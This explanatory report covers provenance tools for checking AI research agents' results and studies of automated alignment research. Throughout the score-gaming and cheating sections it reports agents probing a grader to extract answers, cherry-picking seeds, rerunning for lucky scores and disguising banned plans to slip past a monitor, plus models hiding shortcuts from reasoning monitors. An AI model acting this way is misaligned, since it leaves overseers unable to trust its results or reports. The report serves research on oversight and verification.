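A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a reader who has the hash can tell whether even one character of the file has changed. The hash doesn't show who made the file or when.

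A digital signature ties the file to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but it is not evidence that the contents are true.

A timestamping service adds a date by signing the hash together with the current time. This proves that the file existed by then, but the file could be much older, so with a timestamp alone an agent could still run an experiment first and file the plan afterwards. A laboratory could require the agent to compute its random seed from the service's reply to the plan. The reported run must then have started after the agent filed the plan, though the agent may still have run the experiment with other seeds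 beforehand.

An append-only public log makes it hard to remove or alter records. The log's software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the hashes of four entries, the root is H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*)). Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved the earlier root can detect it. A reader can confirm that the second entry is in the log by recomputing the root from that entry and just two hashes, *a* and H(*c*, *d*). For a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent monitors compare the roots they receive, though they cannot detect a run that nobody submitted.

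An attestation is a signed statement that a person, program or chip carried out a given step on given inputs. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose encrypted memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs that hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The program can add hashes of its inputs and outputs to the signed statement. A reader can then check which program ran on which files without trusting the person who ran it, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

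### How software developers combine them

With in-toto, a framework that began at New York University, a project's owner signs a list of the steps that produce a program and who may perform each one. Each step produces a signed record containing the hashes of its input and output files. If someone swaps a file between testing and packaging, its hash in the packaging record won't match the one in the testing record.

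SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard Google started, grades how well a build's records resist forgery. At level 1 a record exists, and at level 2 the service that built the software signs it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the code it is building. An AI research agent needs the same restriction, because an agent that can use the key can sign a false record of its own work.

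With Sigstore, developers don't have to keep a signing key secret for years. A developer logs in with an ordinary online account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account and expires after ten minutes. The developer signs a file with the key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Users can later check that this account signed the file while the certificate was valid.

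In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that applies these methods to AI models. It hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Someone who downloads the model can check that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are the ones the publisher signed, but not how the publisher trained the model. A laboratory could sign a dataset or a folder of experiment logs in the same way.

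### Tracing 84.2%

Suppose a table in a paper by an AI research agent reports 84.2% accuracy on a test of 500 questions. The agent's software has recorded a chain of links from that table cell to the underlying files.

| Link | Record | What the signed hashes rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table cell | "84.2%" comes from run 37 | Someone later linking the number to a different run | Whether the agent linked it to the right run |
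| Log entry | Run 37: 421 of 500 correct | Someone editing the score afterwards | Unreported runs, or a metric that doesn't fit the claim |
| Seed | 17 | Someone later substituting another seed | Whether the agent picked 17 for its score |
| Code version | Hash of the code folder | Someone releasing different code from the version on record | Bugs and faulty scoring |
| Data | Hashes of the training and test files | Someone exchanging the files later | Leaked answers, or questions that test the wrong thing |

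The reader first checks that 421/500 is 0.842, then hashes the released files and compares the hashes with those in the record. These steps take seconds. However, an ordinary signature shows only that the signer claims run 37 used this code and data. If an enclave ran the test and signed the hashes, the reader no longer has to rely on the signer's claim.

The misattribution study found that AI-written papers often fail at the first link, between a reported result and the run that produced it. If an agent takes 84.2% from a baseline's run, reports it as its own method's result and signs the paper, the signature is still valid. To catch the error, someone has to compare the label in the table with the label in the log.

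Unreported runs are harder to detect. If runs of this method with different seeds average 82.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, the best of 20 runs will score about 84.2% on average. An agent could report only that run, with its genuine log, seed, code version and data hash, and all the checks would pass.

A laboratory could keep an AI agent from hiding experimental runs by having the program that starts experiments add a numbered entry to a public log before each run. A reader who sees run 37 can then ask for the earlier 36. The method works only if the agent can't run experiments on another computer.

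The data hashes help detect leakage if the reader can also see the training file. The reader can use the hash to confirm that the file is the recorded one, then search it for the test questions, though a simple search would miss reworded ones.

### Proposals for tracing claims

Ordinary logging tools record each call to a model or program, which doesn't tell a reader which result supports which sentence. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a log in which every claim is an object of its own. Their example is an agent that reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment showed less:

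1. The system records the experiment log and the draft paper, each with its hash.
2. A program extracts the claim from the draft and links it to a row and value in the experiment log.
3. A checker compares the two numbers, marks the claim "unsupported" and stores both values.
4. If the agent corrects the draft, the log keeps the old claim along with the new one.

The log would also record rejected candidates and failed replications, so a reader could see what the agent had discarded, including the other 19 runs in the example above. Yin and colleagues describe this design but haven't tested it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a working checker that does the comparison in step 3 on ordinary result files, without a special log.

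*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that accurate logging would not prevent. The AI Scientist set out to reduce the resources used in training without losing accuracy. Its new method increased both accuracy and resource use, but its paper still claimed "improved training efficiency" and cited the accuracy as support. Every number could have been logged correctly, so to catch the error, a checker needs to compare the claim with the original aim as well as with the logs.

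Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring four things: how many claims link to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for a manuscript-writing system, would link each number to a code version, data hash, seed, computing environment and logs, but this part is not yet implemented.

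The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built a working system for a narrower task, described in *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*. The open-source program answers a research question from a set of trusted documents, then runs an LLM judge on every citation in the answer. The judge checks whether the source supports the claim, whether the answer leaves out part of the source's message, and whether the source is strong enough evidence. The program stores each verdict and the reason for it alongside the answer.

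NIST's description gives no error rates or costs. The stored verdicts make the judge's mistakes easier to find but don't prevent them. The system also checks documents rather than experiments, so it couldn't trace the 84.2% figure.

### Evaluations inside secure hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built and tested a way to evaluate a secret model on secret test questions. The model's owner and the auditor first check the chip's signed statement of which software the enclave is running. Each then encrypts their files so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with signed hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A user can later ask for a signed statement that the model answering their prompts is the one that got this score.

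The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues compared this setup with an ordinary processor and a GPU.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

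At these speeds, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave costs 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it runs on an ordinary processor. The enclave itself only doubles the price. Most of the lost accuracy comes from storing the model's weights at lower precision, which Schnabl and colleagues did on both processors to fit the model into memory. The processor without an enclave scored nearly as low.

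Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with secure enclaves could bring the overhead down to about five times, but they didn't test this. At five times the GPU's price, 100,000 tokens would cost 60 cents, which is affordable for most evaluations.

Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks in which researchers broke into enclaves. Repeating the evaluation on chips from different manufacturers would make a false score harder to produce, because an attacker would have to compromise all of them. But it would also make a leak more likely, since a single compromised chip could expose the model or the questions. If the model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, the enclave will still sign the low score.

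### Proofs of evaluation and training

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It convinces a verifier that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the secret inputs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for evaluating a language model whose weights are secret:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and what range of scores is acceptable.
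2. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that works like a hash.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them to the owner.
4. The owner runs the model on the texts and sends the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score falls in the range.

Because the commitment comes before the questions, the owner can't adjust the model to suit them. But the owner now has the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version.

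The proof turns the model's calculations into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the auditor tests one of *p* possible points at random, a wrong polynomial submitted by the owner passes with probability at most *d*/*p*. For a degree of one million and 2⁶¹ possible points, this probability is less than one in a trillion. The auditor can therefore catch a false calculation without repeating it.

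Liang and colleagues found that generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verifying a proof took less than half a second. These times are for texts of 512 tokens and cover the main operations in the network, not a complete audit. If each of 500 questions took 131 seconds, proving the whole test would take about 18 hours. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, which may behave slightly differently from the one customers use.

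Liang and colleagues' proof doesn't show how the owner trained the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as much harder than proving a single use of a model, because training takes many steps and often involves randomness. According to Liang and colleagues, an earlier system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. At that rate, a thousand steps would take more than ten days.

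Proofs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) take less computation if the developer updates only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on how many weights the developer adds. Proving 10,000 steps would therefore take between 47 and 87 hours, though a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. Automated alignment researchers could use this for small experiments, but nobody has proved the full training of a large language model. Even a complete proof would not solve the best-of-20 problem, because a developer could train 20 models and prove the training of only the best one.

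### Written reasoning as a record

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal things that no other log would. In Epoch AI's experiment, Fable 5 reran near-identical training runs, and its transcript was the only place it admitted why. A signature can show that the model produced the reasoning, but not that the reasoning explains the model's actions.

A mistake at Google showed how training can make this record less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of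 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating less. A reader of that reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was one small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

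Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. Models with better initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and later training can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls the tests imperfect measures but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reaches a similar conclusion from its own testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

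These abilities can also go unnoticed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

An admission in the agent's reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, but finding no admission is only weak evidence that the work was honest. A laboratory should keep the reasoning but use the commands and files as its main record of what the agent did.

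### Secrecy, stolen keys and misplaced trust

Companies have good reasons to keep model weights and test questions secret, but they can publish a hash of a file now and show the file to an auditor later. For short files, they need to add a long random value before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise hash every possible value and find the match. An accuracy from 0 to 100% with one decimal place, for example, has only 1,001 possible values. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs let outsiders verify a result without seeing the files, but outsiders can't look for mistakes in the analysis code if it also stays secret.

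A thief who steals a signing key can produce false records with valid signatures. Short-lived keys limit the damage, and a public log lets the real owner spot signatures they didn't make. The log also prevents the thief from inserting a new record among older entries. An AI research agent may be able to sign false records without stealing a key if the key is on the machine where it works, so the laboratory should keep the key on a separate system that records the agent's runs itself.

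All this is extra work, and most developers of research agents don't yet release even unsigned logs. Yin and colleagues accept that their full design may be unrealistic in the short term and suggest starting with five requirements, including a permanent identifier for every claim, figure and log, and a record of every rejected candidate. Experience with ordinary software suggests that developers adopt signing more readily when it is automatic. The npm and PyPI package registries accept Sigstore attestations, which a build service can create without the developer handling a key. An AI research agent's software could do the same at the end of each run.

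Readers may also take "signed" to mean "correct". In 2024, a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, hid a backdoor in two releases and signed them with a valid key. An engineer discovered it only after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. A record linking the release to its public source code could have helped, because the release contained a malicious script that was missing from the public code. But the maintainer had put the rest of the backdoor there, disguised as test files, and a record of the build would have listed those files as legitimate inputs.

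## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

To learn whether a training method found by an AI agent makes a model more honest, someone has to try the method and measure the result, even if a signed log records every run the agent made. Researchers at Anthropic did this in two studies in 2026, using alignment problems on which a program could score each attempt.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

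People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes, so a good training method has to make the strong model more accurate than the weak one. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers was better.

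The score for each method was the "performance gap recovered",

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method, and *c* is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the method scores 0.75.

Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. They proposed methods, trained models and shared findings on a forum. They got scores by sending their predictions to a server that held the correct answers. Their best method scored 0.97. Two of the human researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

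This comparison favours the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would work for 112 hours. The people also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

### Gaming the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher.
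- On coding problems, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked.
- Agents trained many models with different random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is 20 percentage points. Correcting one answer then raises the score by 0.005, enough for the agent to notice. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, which in this example would add at most 0.025. But they had unlimited submissions, so an agent could have extracted every answer.

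Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team disqualified the gamed entries it detected, but nobody knows whether it missed any.

Some of the tricks that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder maths and coding questions that the team had reserved to test whether methods would generalise. A trick can pass such a test whenever the new questions share the pattern it exploits.

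The team therefore took two methods that agents had developed on the chat task and tried them on maths and coding. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method performs at that scale.

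### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task and designed stronger safeguards. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
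| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how someone measures success | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
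| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

Five agents worked on each failure until they stopped making progress, for at most 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. After seeing the score, it tried again.

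Each failure had three to five visible benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 43%, while the ordinary average is 50%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy ones.

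People chose the benchmarks, which removed another opportunity for cheating. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested two open-source research agents and found that the agents picked easier benchmarks and avoided representative ones.

### What each safeguard is meant to catch

Before training a model, the agent writes a short paper that explains its method and reasoning. The system freezes this paper and later publishes it beside the score, so the agent can't invent a rationale after seeing the result. As with preregistration by human researchers, the frozen paper doesn't stop an agent from trying many methods and reporting the best.

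Claude Opus 4.8 then monitors the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark questions, or training data written by the agent or a larger model. Without this rule, an agent could raise its score by training on the test or by copying a better-behaved model. A second monitor rejects papers that don't match their code, the most common integrity failure in Lee and colleagues' audit, and papers that omit details needed to repeat the run. Because the first monitor runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same problems they do.

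Approval covers only the exact code that the monitors read. If the agent edits the code, the evaluator won't score the method until the monitors approve it again. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless version and run a different one.

A separate evaluator loads the trained model, tests it on questions the agents never see, and returns only total scores. This prevents agents from reporting invented scores. It also makes the answer-changing trick much harder, because the agents submit a model instead of a list of predictions.

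For each failure, the team also held out one benchmark to catch methods that work only on the visible benchmarks. The held-out questions are stored in files that the agents' programs don't have permission to read, because they belong to a separate user account, so keeping them secret doesn't depend on the agents obeying a rule.

A capability check looks for methods that make the model safer but less useful. The evaluator tests general knowledge, school maths and the ability to follow instructions. It rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three falls entirely below the untrained model's.

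After the search, Chen and colleagues ran two more kinds of test. They ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These audits could expose a method that worked only with the format of the benchmarks. The team also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, to catch tricks that depend on one small model.

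### A lenient capability check

The capability check had too few questions to detect moderate damage. Chen and colleagues explain that a method would usually pass unless a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, and in five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. In the reward hacking run, the maths score fell by 10 points.

Requiring two confidence intervals not to overlap is also stricter than testing the difference between the scores directly. If the intervals are equally wide, a direct test needs a drop only 1/√2 times as large, about 8 to 9 points here, and would probably have flagged the loss of instruction-following in all five runs. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes the methods as "largely preserving" capability, which fits the evidence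 better than the original "preserving".

### Results on unseen tests

The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. The team then chose the leading methods with the best held-out scores for auditing, so the benchmark was no longer an independent test of them. The results on larger models are also less independent than they look because they used the same benchmark. Petri provides a cleaner test because the team didn't use it to choose the methods. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in nearly all the Petri audits.

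For two failures, the team audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Further gains on the benchmarks made little difference to audit results, perhaps because agents had begun to overfit the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell.

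The winning fix for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but only about 28% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The winning fix for prompt injection closed 79% and about 86%, respectively. The scales aren't equivalent, since the audit's judge scores the worst moment in each conversation. Still, a reader who saw only the benchmark figures would think the two fixes were about equally good.

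### Agents against 28 researchers

For a human baseline, the team paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The human researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't improve their ideas, which is why Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In six of the seven cases, the agents' first attempt didn't beat the best human idea. On deception, the best human and AI methods both worked mainly by training the model on its own honest answers. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from testing and revising.

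Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, while human ideas closed 20% on average. These figures compare the best method from each run with an average human idea. The best human idea closed 68%.

In another test, the team gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 runs and let them choose their own in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

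### The best of 150

The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure. Each score depends partly on luck, so picking the highest favours lucky methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the result upwards but don't estimate by how much. The human ideas had less chance to benefit from luck, because there were at most seven per failure and the team trained each one with three random seeds.

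Suppose random noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, the methods' true quality has a standard deviation of *τ*, and both are normally distributed. The best of 150 scores will then overstate that method's true quality by an average of about

2.65 *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²).

If the noise is 4 percentage points and all the methods are equally good (*τ* = 0), the winner will look about 11 points better than it is. If true quality varies by 12 points, the bias is only about 3 points, because the winner is more likely to be one of the better methods. Selection bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 82%, but it could easily explain a small lead over another method.

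Testing the winner again on new questions removes this bias, as long as nobody uses the new scores to choose another winner. A laboratory could also score the top ten methods several times before choosing one.

### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each part of a record for suspicious behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged records in full. They found cheating attempts in 39 of the methods (2.4%).

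In 26 of these 39 attempts, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the monitor. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the team reported none of them as a winning method.

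The true number of attempts could be higher, because the team didn't plant known cheats to measure the monitor's catch rate. If it catches 60%, there were about 65 attempts. The second review removes false alarms but can't find cheating that the first one missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not.

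### When the audit becomes the target

In further experiments, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve Petri scores directly by training GLM-4-32B, an open model, to behave better on ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring version scored 48 on safety, but the team rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version scored about 22. Without a check for excessive refusals, the agents would have appeared to make twice as much progress.

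The team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap using around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the agent chose its method using the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the 65% may overstate how well the model it trained behaves elsewhere. An independent comparison would need tests that the agent hadn't used.

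### What a held-out benchmark can establish

A held-out benchmark can show whether an improvement extends beyond the questions used to find it. Chen and colleagues had agents improve performance on a single prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on one unseen benchmark, and it made performance worse on another.

The conclusion applies only to failures similar to those in the benchmark. The team deliberately chose held-out tests for failures with the same cause as those in the visible tests. For deception, both sets tested whether a model lies under pressure, so a good result doesn't show that the model will refuse an instruction to lie.

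Rare failures are also hard to rule out. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each. If a model passes all 200, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. In a million similar conversations, that would mean up to 15,000 failures.

The team did not test for other failures that may appear only during days of work or after further training on other tasks. Some alignment questions also have no clear score, a problem that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines. The study therefore supports claims that particular methods reduce particular failures, but not a claim that the resulting models are safe to release.

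Both teams published their code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on open models, but not the tests on Anthropic's unreleased version of Opus 4.8. No outside team appears to have published a replication of either study. OpenAI, which also hopes to automate alignment research, doesn't report a comparable experiment.

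## Why a set of checked results can still mislead about alignment

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely the model is to be safe to deploy, as well as which methods reduce which failures. An overall safety assessment is an estimate of that probability based on many research results. It might be a formal report, a collection of test results or one person's judgement. The estimate can be badly wrong even if every result behind it has passed its checks.

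### Plans to hand over the research

Several researchers have proposed that AI should eventually do most alignment research. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike suggested that people could build a system that helps them find better alignment techniques, and continue from there, rather than having to solve alignment once and for all. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), aims for AI that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts, and argues that this is easier than directly aligning a system far more capable than people. Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) discusses when developers could let AI agents replace human safety researchers.

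*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that such a plan could lead a company to release a dangerous model by mistake. It considers a hypothetical chain in which each generation of agents studies the alignment of the next. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The argument doesn't depend on any agent sabotaging the research.

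### Four premises

Nobody can directly measure the alignment of a new, very capable model, because researchers can't safely give it the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. So they use proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on other models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what these results imply about the new model's alignment.

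The second premise is that this judgement is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues contrast "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, with "fuzzy" ones that have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", despite a lack of evidence. An agent that learns from flawed human judgements will make similar mistakes. Agents also make fuzzy judgements within tasks that look crisp. To test a model for misbehaviour, an agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build each scenario and how to interpret the transcript.

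Third, the remaining errors are correlated. Agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and papers share methods and assumptions. Some of these connections are hard to see. Many papers could also become unreliable at once if they all relied on models lacking some ability and a new model gained it.

Finally, a wrong assessment may not be corrected in time. Physicists abandoned the aether after decades of experiments and new theory, but alignment researchers may discover that an assessment was overoptimistic only after a misaligned model is released. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin contrasts this problem with training an AI system to make money. A developer could start with a virtual trading account and then move to a real one, getting more direct feedback as the risk gradually grows. Griffin doubts that alignment research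 has a similar series of steps.

This last premise is the most open to dispute. If models improve gradually, a mistaken theory may fail first on a model too weak to do much harm, and researchers can correct it. Griffin accepts that much depends on how gradual progress is and whether lessons from current models apply to superhuman ones. The premise is therefore strongest for a model much more capable than any its developers have studied.

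### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors by AI agents may be harder to find:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.
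3. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so their papers are more closely correlated than papers by different people.
4. Agents produce far more research. An assessment may draw on so many papers that nobody can work out how they depend on one another.
5. Alignment methods for very capable systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Some evidence already supports the first reason. When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for mentioning shortcuts, the model mentioned them less but did not take fewer. The fifth reason is mostly a prediction. People have accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read in full, but they had a proof assistant to check it, and no equivalent exists for a safety assessment.

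Many current errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether more errors survive review in AI-written alignment research than in human work, so their comparison is plausible but untested.

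### Two checks that miss the same errors

Correlated errors make additional checks less useful. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false, and each available check catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. One check would pass 120 false claims and 630 true ones, so 16% of the passing claims would be false. A second check that makes its mistakes independently would pass 48 of those false claims and 567 of the true ones, reducing the false share to 7.8%.

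Now suppose that neither check can detect 100 of the false claims, perhaps because both checkers share a mistaken idea. Each check still catches 180 of the 300 false claims, or 60%, but all 180 are among the 200 detectable ones, so it misses 10% of those. Together, the two checks miss only two detectable claims, plus all 100 undetectable ones.

| Checks | False claims that pass: independent errors | Share of passing claims | False claims that pass: shared blind spot | Share of passing claims |
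|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 16.0% | 120 | 16.0% |
| 2 | 48 | 7.8% | 102 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 19 | 3.6% | 100 | 16.4% |

When the checks share a blind spot, the second barely helps and the third makes the results slightly worse, because it removes another 57 true claims and almost no false ones.

Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, because each catches 60% of errors whether or not the two are independent. A laboratory would have to give both checks the same planted errors and count how many both miss. It would expect 16% if the checks were independent, but would find 34% here. The test works only if someone thinks to plant the kind of error that the checks miss.

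### Ten reassuring papers

An assessment can also go wrong even when none of its papers contains an error. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming (a likelihood ratio of 3). If the papers are independent, each divides the odds of scheming by 3, so together they divide them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The probability of scheming falls to about 4 in a million.

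But suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of what drives a model's behaviour, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong. If it is, the papers reveal nothing, because a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. After *n* papers, the odds of scheming are

(1/4) × (0.9/3ⁿ + 0.1).

The first term in brackets shrinks with every paper, but the second never changes.

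| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming if all share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

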